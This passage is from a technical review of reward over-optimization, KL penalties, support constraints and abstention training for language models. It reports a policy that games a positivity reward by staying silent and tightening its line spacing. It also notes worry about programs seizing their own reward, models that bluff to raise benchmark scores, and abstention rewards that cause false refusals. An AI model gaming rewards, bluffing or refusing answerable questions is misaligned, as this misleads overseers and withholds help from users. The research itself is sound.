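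A single reward model can also be trained to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers the scores of these selected answers relative to ordinary answers, while a second term in the training objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference data. An answer can keep a high score only if lowering it would conflict with those data. On a summarization task, summaries selected with the pessimistic model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for those selected with the original reward model.

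Xu, Kang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning against the pessimistic model with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data distribution and still performed well, which agrees with BSPO's finding that a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes over-optimization as drift away from good answers that the data cover. Its method uses the chi-squared divergence, as CQL does in effect.

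### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues apply pessimism to factual claims. They found that reward models, too, fall back on a blind guess when a question is unfamiliar. They trained two versions of a reward model to judge whether answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. In both, half of the familiar training examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in the first version and all incorrect in the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first version moved toward rating every answer correct, and the second toward rating every answer incorrect.

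Many reward models learn from answers written by people or by a stronger model. Suppose GPT-3.5 writes biographies of little-known people and gets most of the details right. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B has never learned these details, so it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. It can still learn that unfamiliar details are usually true. When Llama 2 7B later makes up a detail, such as a birthplace in Leeds, the reward model is likely to score it highly.

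Kang and colleagues avoid this by having the same base model supply the answers. They fine-tune Llama 2 7B to write biographies, sample from it, and label each claim true or false with FActScore's automatic fact-checker. They then train a reward model, also based on Llama 2 7B, on the labeled claims. Where the base model lacks knowledge, its samples are mostly wrong, so most of the unfamiliar claims in the training data are labeled false. The reward model lacks the same knowledge, so it learns to guess "false" on unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues call this a conservative reward model.

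Their reward gives 2 points for each true claim and subtracts 3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true therefore has an expected reward of 5p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 60%. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of unfamiliar claims are true in the GPT-3.5 data and 20% in the Llama data. The reward model trained on the GPT-3.5 data would then give unfamiliar claims an average of 1 point each, so the policy could raise its score by inventing more of them. The one trained on the Llama data would give them an average of −2, so the policy would score higher by leaving them out.

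Overrating claims does more harm than underrating them on unfamiliar subjects because the policy has few true claims to lose. If only two of its ten claims about an obscure person are true, stating all ten scores −20, stating none scores 0, and stating only the two true ones scores 4. A reward model that approves every claim therefore loses the policy 24 points compared with a perfect one, while a model that rejects every claim loses it 4.

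The result is reversed on a familiar subject with eight true claims out of ten, where approving everything loses 6 points and rejecting everything loses 16. Lowering all scores equally would therefore be a bad policy. A conservative reward model should avoid this problem because it uses its blind guess only for unfamiliar subjects.

### Results on factual accuracy

Kang and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 2 7B on biographies and on book and film plots. The first had only supervised fine-tuning on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. The other two had this fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, one with a standard reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and one with the conservative model. Each reward model was trained on 10,000 labeled examples with the same prompts. The table shows the average share of claims that were true according to FActScore.

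| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | With standard reward model | With conservative reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

These shares correspond to roughly 11, 9 and 6 false claims for every ten true ones in biographies, and 12, 9 and 3 in plots. Accuracy improved without reducing the number of true claims. The two models trained with reinforcement learning made about the same number, and the one with the conservative reward model made at least as many as the supervised model at every level of unfamiliarity. By contrast, when Becker and colleagues limited training answers to claims the base model could recall, accuracy rose but the number of true claims fell.

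One test question was about the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson. The supervised model's answer described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The answer from the model trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets. The second answer is still wrong, since *Sam and Friends* was a television program, but its error is smaller and it leaves out most of the invented detail.

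The standard reward model overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects by a wide margin, while the conservative one did not. But the better results may be due partly to better coverage of the policy's answers, which BSPO is also designed to maintain, and not only to pessimism. The conservative model was trained on answers much like those it later scored, because both sets came from the same base model with similar fine-tuning, whereas the standard model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and then scored Llama's. To separate the two effects, one could train a reward model on Llama's samples but balance the labels on unfamiliar subjects, so that its default prediction for them was no longer "false".

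FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If it tends to score vague claims as correct, training could teach the model to make them, and the evaluation would not detect the problem. The answers were also short, because the supervised examples were single sentences. In the published version of their paper, Kang and colleagues add that their account applies better to wholly unfamiliar questions than to the many that are partly familiar.

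### Supported text can be false

BSPO and the conservative reward model treat the invented birthplace differently. If the reward data contain many biographies, "Leeds" is a plausible word after "born in", and its probability easily exceeds 0.0001. BSPO therefore leaves its value unchanged, and whether the claim is rewarded depends on the reward model's score. If the person was really born in a tiny village, the first part of the village's name may fall below that threshold. BSPO would then penalize the true birthplace but not the invented one. The conservative reward model doesn't penalize rare words, but it would probably reject both places because it can't verify either.

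So BSPO's support constraint defends against strange text that the reward model scores too highly, but most confabulations are not strange. The constraint could still help indirectly by keeping the policy where the reward model's judgments of facts are accurate. A conservative reward model could provide those judgments. Dai and colleagues note that BSPO is compatible with better reward training, but they did not test it with a reward for factual accuracy.

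No published experiment appears to compare a support constraint with a KL penalty on factual accuracy while keeping everything else the same. BSPO's experiments compare the two rules but measure preference. Kang and colleagues measure factual accuracy, but both of their long-answer reinforcement learning runs use a KL penalty of strength 0.5 and neither uses a support constraint.

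## What happens on unfamiliar questions?

A support constraint works at the ledge because the robot can still take a recorded action, the ramp. But in a building that appears in no record, the robot has no recorded action to take.

In a question about an unknown person, the state is unfamiliar but the action is familiar. The name in the question is part of the state, and it is new, while "Born in Leeds" is a very ordinary thing to write. The comparison with unfamiliar states in offline reinforcement learning is loose, because almost every prompt is new word for word and models handle most of them well. Here, a prompt counts as new when its answer depends on something the model never learned.

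BSPO restricts training to text that the reward model's data support, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of prompt may have no answer that the reward model can judge. If no continuation were supported, BSPO would give every token the same minimum value and so provide no basis for choosing among them. In practice, BSPO would probably not flag such a prompt, because its support estimate gives common words a normal probability after almost any question.

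### Steering back to familiar states

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that research on offline reinforcement learning has concentrated on unseen actions and neglected unseen states. A robot can end up in an unseen state by taking an unseen action, by chance, or because something such as wind disturbs it. Training never adjusts the policy for such states, so its actions there are arbitrary and may take the robot further from its training data.

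Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to find its way back. It fits a dynamics model M, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For each recorded step from s to s′, it adds random noise to s to get a nearby state ŝ. It then trains the policy to choose an action at ŝ that leads to s′, using the loss

exp(α V(s′)) / exp(α V(s)) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

where V is the estimated value of a state. The squared distance measures how far from s′ the robot would land. The factor in front gives more weight to steps that lead to better states. With α = 1, a step that raises the value by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged, so the policy learns to return to good states in particular.

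Mao and colleagues tested SCAS on simulated robots and measured reward. On a running robot, policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC often entered unseen states with very low value, while the SCAS policy stayed almost entirely in recorded states. When the researchers added noise to the robots' actions for up to 40 steps per episode, SCAS scored higher than the three methods they compared it with. Without the noise, SCAS totaled 765 on the nine locomotion datasets used earlier, slightly below SPOT, and 411 on the mazes, second to ANQ.

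The method doesn't transfer directly to questions. A robot slightly off its path needs almost the same action as it would on the path, but changing a few letters in a name can make it refer to a different person. Training a model to give the original person's birthplace for the altered name would teach it to confabulate. Mao and colleagues limit SCAS to continuous control and say that discrete problems would need a different way of altering states.

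The model can't avoid the question, but it can still reach a familiar state. If it looks up a document, the answer becomes part of its context, and reading an answer from a page is a familiar task. If it says it doesn't know, it ends the answer without making a claim. A counterpart to SCAS could alter the names in answerable questions and train the model to either look up a document or say it doesn't know.

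Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PhantomBench* by recombining pieces of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarding any that appeared in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. They count every response that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether the concept exists, but on 33.4% of questions about what it means. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the low rates reflect general caution.

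### Why a KL penalty may constrain little

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty gives little protection in a new state, even though it keeps the policy close to a trusted one. They consider a program that maximizes an imperfect reward while staying close to an imitator, a model that predicts what trusted demonstrators would do. A base model is roughly an imitator of the people who wrote its training text.

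The problem arises because the imitator doesn't match the demonstrators exactly. Let H be the demonstrators' policy, β the imitator's and π the learned policy. Training the imitator makes KL(H, β) small, and the penalty makes KL(π, β) small. This doesn't guarantee that KL(π, H) is small, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. Suppose the demonstrators never jump from the ledge, while the imitator and the learned policy both jump 1% of the time. Then KL(π, β) is 0 and KL(H, β) is about 0.01, but KL(π, H) is infinite.

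In a new situation, the imitator can't know what the demonstrators would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. An optimizer can look for those actions that earn a high reward and make them much more common. Cohen and colleagues add that a careful imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, and that maximizing a reward is simple in that a short program can describe it.

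The theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For any program that predicts the demonstrators, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts that they will maximize reward. The second program needs only Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and a search for a high-reward policy. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event happens, so the second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

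When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. A policy that switches to that behavior has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ · log 2. If Δ is 20, this bound is about 14, however long the behavior continues. The divergence doesn't keep growing because the imitator, given a history of the new behavior, predicts more of it.

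More training data barely helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and more data only leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, so the simplest one remaining takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of driverless cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

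Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned about programs that seize control of their own reward, but their reasoning also applies to confabulation. Suppose the people who write training answers always admit when they don't know something. An imitator's training examples show this for some subjects but don't guarantee it for a new one, so the imitator gives an invented answer some probability. Training against a reward model that overrates detail can then make that answer common.

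### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. One copy of the model played a student in a conversation. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher and received a reward from 0 to 1 for each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. Instead of using the usual penalty, they capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 per conversation.

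With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens allowed. It used up much of its KL allowance early in the conversation, after which staying silent added very little KL. With a limit of 10, it was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the unmodified model's conversations over those with a limit of 20 in 88.7% of comparisons, and over those with a limit of 10 in 84.7%.

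With a KL divergence of 10 from the base model, a policy can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The learned policy therefore probably differs more from the people who produced the training data than from the base model trained on that data. In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, the policy was silent at least as often, even though the KL divergence per token was lower.

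The experiment measured how positive the student's replies sounded and how good the conversations were, not factual accuracy. It also left one step of the argument untested, because silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

The theorem relies on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and it proves only that a harmful policy with a low KL divergence exists, not that training would find it. It also counts the divergence over a program's whole life, whereas a chatbot trained on one answer at a time would be penalized in every answer for switching. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a divergence of 14 would take 1.4 points off the reward each time, which could be enough to prevent the switch. But the policy often doesn't need to switch to confabulate, because the base model already guesses.

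### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

Suppose three plausible models predict how a demonstrator would answer a question about an obscure person's birthplace. The numbers are invented.

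| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds | 90% | 5% | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| Hull | 5% | 90% | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| York | 5% | 5% | 90% | 33% | 5% |
| Ask for help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |

An ordinary imitator averages the models' probabilities, so a policy that always answers "Leeds" has a KL divergence of only 1.1 from it. The same policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is 3.0. If all three models gave "Ulm" a probability of at least 97% as Einstein's birthplace, the pessimistic imitator would ask for help at most 3% of the time.

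If the set includes the correct model of the demonstrators, the minimum is never higher than the demonstrators' probability. A policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrators, and it never does anything they would never do. A large enough set includes the correct model with high probability, but a larger set also produces more disagreement and more requests for help, and in the extreme case every action gets zero probability.

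Asking for help is very close to abstention. The imitator withholds an answer because the data leave the question open, and it can do so without ever having seen anyone write "I don't know". But in this theory, a demonstrator responds to each request for help, the response becomes new data, and the probability of asking eventually approaches zero. A chatbot that abstains usually gets no answer back. The imitator also predicts what demonstrators would say, so it would confidently repeat a misconception they all shared.

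Nobody has tested the proposal, because the exact method requires far too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Does a support constraint avoid the problem?

A constraint to the demonstrators' exact support would avoid the problem completely by excluding everything they never do, but developers have only an estimate of that support. A threshold on the imitator's probabilities blocks individual tokens that are too rare, but not an unlikely series of more common ones. Choosing a token below BSPO's threshold of 0.0001 with certainty adds more than 9.2 to the KL divergence, so the teacher with a limit of 10 could do this only about once per conversation, and the threshold would have allowed nearly all of its behavior.

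The estimate can also be too narrow. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted neural networks to demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted an average action and a variance, which should be large where the network has little data. Instead, the variance collapsed toward zero away from the demonstrations. The KL penalty contains the term

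(difference between the average actions)² / (2 · variance of the fitted policy)

For a difference of 0.3, this term is 4.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 45 at a variance of 0.001. The penalty therefore pulled hardest toward the fitted policy in unfamiliar states, where that policy's actions were poor. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has the opposite fault of leaving too many actions open in new situations.

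Rudner and colleagues' remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. On a door-opening task, they kept the same average actions and changed only the variance. The robot succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process, but never more than 20% of the time with ensembles or other neural-network estimates of variance. This suggests that ensembles may be a poor substitute for the pessimistic imitator, though the experiment measured task success on robots that kept learning online.

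For factual claims, the estimate of support has to detect missing knowledge about subjects that weren't used to build it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this works much better for some errors than for others. They call any wrong answer a "hallucination" and classify wrong answers by whether they depend on the subject's name. If a model invents a birthplace for an unknown person named Brenda Johnston, blocking its attention to her name changes little. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error comes from a strong learned association with his name.

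On 12,293 questions, Llama 3 8B gave 7,381 wrong answers that depended little on the name and 1,406 that came from associations with it. When detection methods compared errors with correct answers, they ranked them correctly 48 to 69% of the time for errors from associations and 86 to 93% of the time for the other errors. After training to refuse, the model refused 33% of the questions that had led to errors from associations and 82% of those that had led to other errors. For the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were errors from associations and 94% were other errors. Wholly unfamiliar people are therefore the easier case for a support estimate, at least when the questions resemble those used to build it.

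*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors that read a model's internal activations perform at nearly random levels on data unlike their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for truthfulness generally fail on new tasks, though they did better between tasks whose probes relied on some of the same internal features. A support constraint avoids Cohen and colleagues' argument only if its estimate of support remains reliable on new inputs, and these results give little reason to assume it will.

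### Facts that changed after training

Some questions are familiar to a model from training, but their answers have since changed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained before that final may name Argentina every time it is asked for the current champions. Errors learned from the training text, like this one, are not confabulations, and a constraint based on consistent recall would not remove them.

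*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters for signs that a fact had changed after their training data ended. The 3,511 questions were about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Measures of confidence and consistency ranked changed facts above unchanged ones 49 to 56% of the time, about the same as chance. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, scored 54%. When the models named someone who had left the post before the cutoff, they were more confident than in the typical correct answer 31% of the time.

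A probe trained on the models' internal activations did much better, at 80 to 93%. It can't detect the change, which happened after the models were trained, so it presumably picks up signs that a post was likely to change hands. It measures more than how often the post changed hands in the past, since a formula based on that rate scored 71% on questions where the probe scored 91%. If a system could check only 20% of its answers against an outside source, using the probe to choose them would catch 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% using uncertainty about the first token.

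The pessimistic imitator would probably miss these errors too. If all its plausible models were trained on text written before 2026, they would all give Argentina a high probability, leaving almost none for a request for help.

Sometimes a model has learned a new fact but still gives the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found cases where both facts were in the weights. In those cases, changing the activations in a single layer replaced the outdated answer 72 to 85% of the time. These are failures of recall, and better prompting or training might fix them. If the fact changed after training, the model needs a current source.

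### Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects?

A model can learn to abstain on one set of questions and still answer confidently on another. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about who held a position or had a relationship at a given time, some of which had no answer. They then tested the models on other subjects. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 1.5B abstained correctly, followed by how often it abstained on answerable questions.

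| Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36, 267 | 18, 103 | 1,266, 1,047 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43, 161 | 28, 133 | 1,052, 665 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5, 1 | 8, 1 | 11, 4 |

After reinforcement learning, the model almost never abstained on the unanswerable questions in HellaSwag (240), MMLU (240) and SQuAD v2 (1,531), although the same training had improved its abstention on the easier set of time questions more than supervised fine-tuning did. Only 12.4% of those training questions lacked an answer, so most of the reward came from answering. Supervised fine-tuning carried over better in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Its correct abstentions on SQuAD v2 rose from 193 to 1,062, but wrong ones also rose, from 19 to 330.

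Even a small change in the prompt can stop a model from admitting that it doesn't know. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out that instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

Other results are more encouraging. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to abstain on mathematics problems and tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes history, medicine and geography. The average F1 score for abstention ranged from 0.472 to 0.677 depending on a training setting, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The paper calls this "hints of generalization". *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that abstention also carried over to PopQA, a test of facts recalled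 from memory, while refusals of answerable questions rose only modestly. The largest gains were in mathematics, which overlapped most with the training.

Part of the difficulty is the threshold for abstaining. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a program learned on TriviaQA which answers to show. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, its confidence scores ranked answers better than before, but the answers it showed did more harm than good by the study's measure. This happened because it had learned its score threshold on TriviaQA. Suppose 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right on one dataset but only 40% on another. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering at that score gains an average of 0.4 points on the first dataset and loses 0.2 on the second.

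*You Only Pass Once* (2026) found the same pattern on reading tasks. A score trained on one task separated answerable from unanswerable questions on another about 93% of the time, but the fixed cutoff for abstaining did not carry over. A developer who uses such a score to estimate support may therefore be able to keep it for a new subject, but will need some questions with known answers from that subject to reset the cutoff.

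## How can a model learn to say that it does not know?

A cutoff for abstaining is useful only if the model has another response to give when its confidence is too low. For the obscure birthday, that response is "I don't know", which the base model in the earlier example gives once in a thousand answers. Both remedies from offline reinforcement learning discourage rare actions. A support constraint with a threshold above 0.001 forbids the only response that makes no false claim, and a divergence penalty penalizes it.

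### The birthday question under a KL penalty

Suppose a right date earns 1, a wrong date loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that can't tell the 365 dates apart scores −0.995 on average by guessing, so without a penalty the best policy always abstains. With a KL penalty of strength λ toward the base model, the best policy satisfies

P("I don't know") / P(any date) = (0.001 / 0.999) · exp(0.995 / λ)

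The model abstains about 95% of the time at a strength of 0.1 and about 0.3% at a strength of 1. It is equally likely to abstain or guess at a strength of 0.995 / log 999, or about 0.14.

This balance point and the chance that training ever samples an abstention both depend on how often the starting model abstains. The last column assumes that the model writes eight answers to each question.

| Starting rate of "I don't know" | Penalty strength at the balance point | Groups of eight with an abstention |
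| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0.07 | 0.0008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 6% | 0.36 | 39% |
| 40% | 2.45 | 98% |

The penalty on abstention is a smaller obstacle than the scarcity of abstentions to sample. If abstention becomes a thousand times rarer, the balance point only halves, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of rarity, but training can sample and reinforce only a thousandth as many abstentions. A support constraint doesn't discourage abstention at all if its threshold is below abstention's starting rate. Otherwise, it blocks abstention completely.

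### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Let c be the chance that the model's answer is right, a the gain for a right answer and b the loss for a wrong one. Answering earns c · a − (1 − c) · b on average. If abstaining earns 0, the model should answer when

c > b / (a + b)

If abstaining earns s instead, the condition is c > (b + s) / (a + b).

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two versions of this reward. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first gave 0 for abstaining, so the break-even confidence was 60%. The second gave −3 for abstaining, which lowered the break-even confidence to zero. On a four-option exam question, a random guess has an expected reward of 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3, or −1.75, which is worse than abstaining under the first version but better under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first version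 abstained more often, while the other increasingly guessed at random. The same pattern appeared on trivia questions.

A KL penalty lowers the break-even point if the starting model rarely abstains. For a reference model that abstains with probability p and otherwise always gives the same answer, the best policy favors answering when

c > (b − λ · log((1 − p) / p)) / (a + b)

With the birthday rewards, a penalty of 0.1 and a starting model that says "I don't know" one time in a thousand, the break-even point is 15% instead of 50%. The policy would then mostly answer questions on which it had, for example, a 30% chance of being right, even though abstaining would score better. In Kang and colleagues' trivia runs, the penalty was also 0.1, but the starting model already said "I don't know" 40% of the time, so the break-even point only moved from 60% to 59%.

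Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the loss b for a wrong answer is 0 and guessing is never worse than abstaining. OpenAI argues that this is a main reason why confabulation persists through the later stages of training. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores 70. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score 40. OpenAI compares this to students who bluff in exams, writing "September 30" when they know only that it was "sometime in autumn".

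OpenAI therefore wants developers to change how they score the main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would not help much while every prominent leaderboard still favored guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and should make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the break-even rule sets the deduction for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). That is 1 point at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

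### What happens under right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code usually uses the same scoring as those tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts how many factual questions models left unanswered before and after training for reasoning. It measures accuracy only on questions that every compared model of the same size attempted.

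| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |

The models stopped abstaining without becoming more accurate. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning had stopped abstaining just as completely, so right-or-wrong rewards can't be the only cause. Imitating answers that always reach a conclusion seems to be enough to cause it. In DeepSeek's much larger models, accuracy did improve, rising on shared questions from 27.5% for V3 to 34.6% for the reasoning model R1, while the number of unattempted questions fell from 480 to 81.

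Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training with a right-or-wrong reward and 8% afterward. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, mostly by having OpenAI's o3-mini delete or blur a necessary detail, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. In a manual check, about 87% of o3-mini's edits worked as intended. Each cell below gives the result of training without the unanswerable problems, followed by the result with them.

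| Model | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% | 57%, 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% | 57%, 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% | 15%, 12% |

The competition set has only 40 problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems increased refusals further but also reduced accuracy more. When 50% of the problems were unanswerable, Qwen 2.5 7B's average on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

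The factual questions in the first column are ones nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. To avoid inventing a birthday, a model must instead refuse a question that has an answer it does not know. Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so the 99% could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer anything factual.

Their reward also gives no credit for abstaining on an answerable question, however little the model knows. It can even make a model refuse hard problems that have answers. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and it solves 5% of the answerable ones, then refusing earns an average reward of 0.10 and trying earns 0.045.

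### Rewarding abstention on answerable questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the rewards from the birthday example: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. When the model had no documents to consult, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. When the reward treated abstentions as wrong, the model stopped abstaining, and its right answers rose to 36.7% and its wrong answers to 63.3%. With the three-valued reward, Qwen 2.5 7B became more cautious, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

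Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which allows a rough check of the break-even rule. They tested Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents, so the results partly measure how well the model reads those documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
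| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 should add abstentions on questions where the model has a 50 to 75% chance of being right. Abstentions rose by 9.7 percentage points, and 6.1 of those points (63%) replaced right answers. That share was 17% for the step from −1 to −0.5, also within the predicted range, but 13% for the step from −0.5 to 0, where the rule predicts 25 to 50%. The comparison is loose because each reward setting was tested in a separate training run. Still, it suggests that a developer can set the model's level of caution by changing this reward, and that at the highest setting most of the extra abstentions are false refusals.

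The standard reward does not discourage pure guesses between two options. If a question asks which of two things is larger, a random guess earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining. On CRAG's comparison questions, the trained model cut wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from more right answers.

*KARL* reports that the same three-valued reward can make a model abstain on everything. This happens because of how GRPO, a common algorithm, scales rewards. For each question, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers are wrong and earn −1 each, and the eighth is an abstention and earns 0. The average is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention's scaled reward is 2.65. If abstaining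 earned −0.9 instead, its scaled reward would still be 2.65, because the standard deviation and the abstention's distance from the average would shrink by the same factor. In such a group, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer encourages abstention equally strongly.

These groups dominate early in training, before the model has learned to answer more questions correctly. In one experiment with small batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All its answers then earned the same reward, so it had nothing left to learn from.

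*KARL*'s remedy is to make the reward depend on the group. If any answer in the group is right, wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. This makes the model much less cautious than the fixed reward does. With groups of eight in which the other seven all attempt an answer, the break-even confidence is about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all questions use the group-based reward.

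The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, answered from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| *KARL*, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| *KARL*, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

*KARL* describes its method as reducing hallucinations while maintaining accuracy. That is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with right-or-wrong training of the same model, the full method gives 13.6 points fewer right answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones, so it is preferable if a wrong answer is more than half as bad as a right one is good. About a third of the abstentions that the second stage added replaced right answers. The full method also held up better on a new subject, biomedical questions,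 where right answers fell from 55.8% to 39.0% with the fixed reward but rose to 57.7% with the group-based one.

### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

A model could also always answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, using the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²

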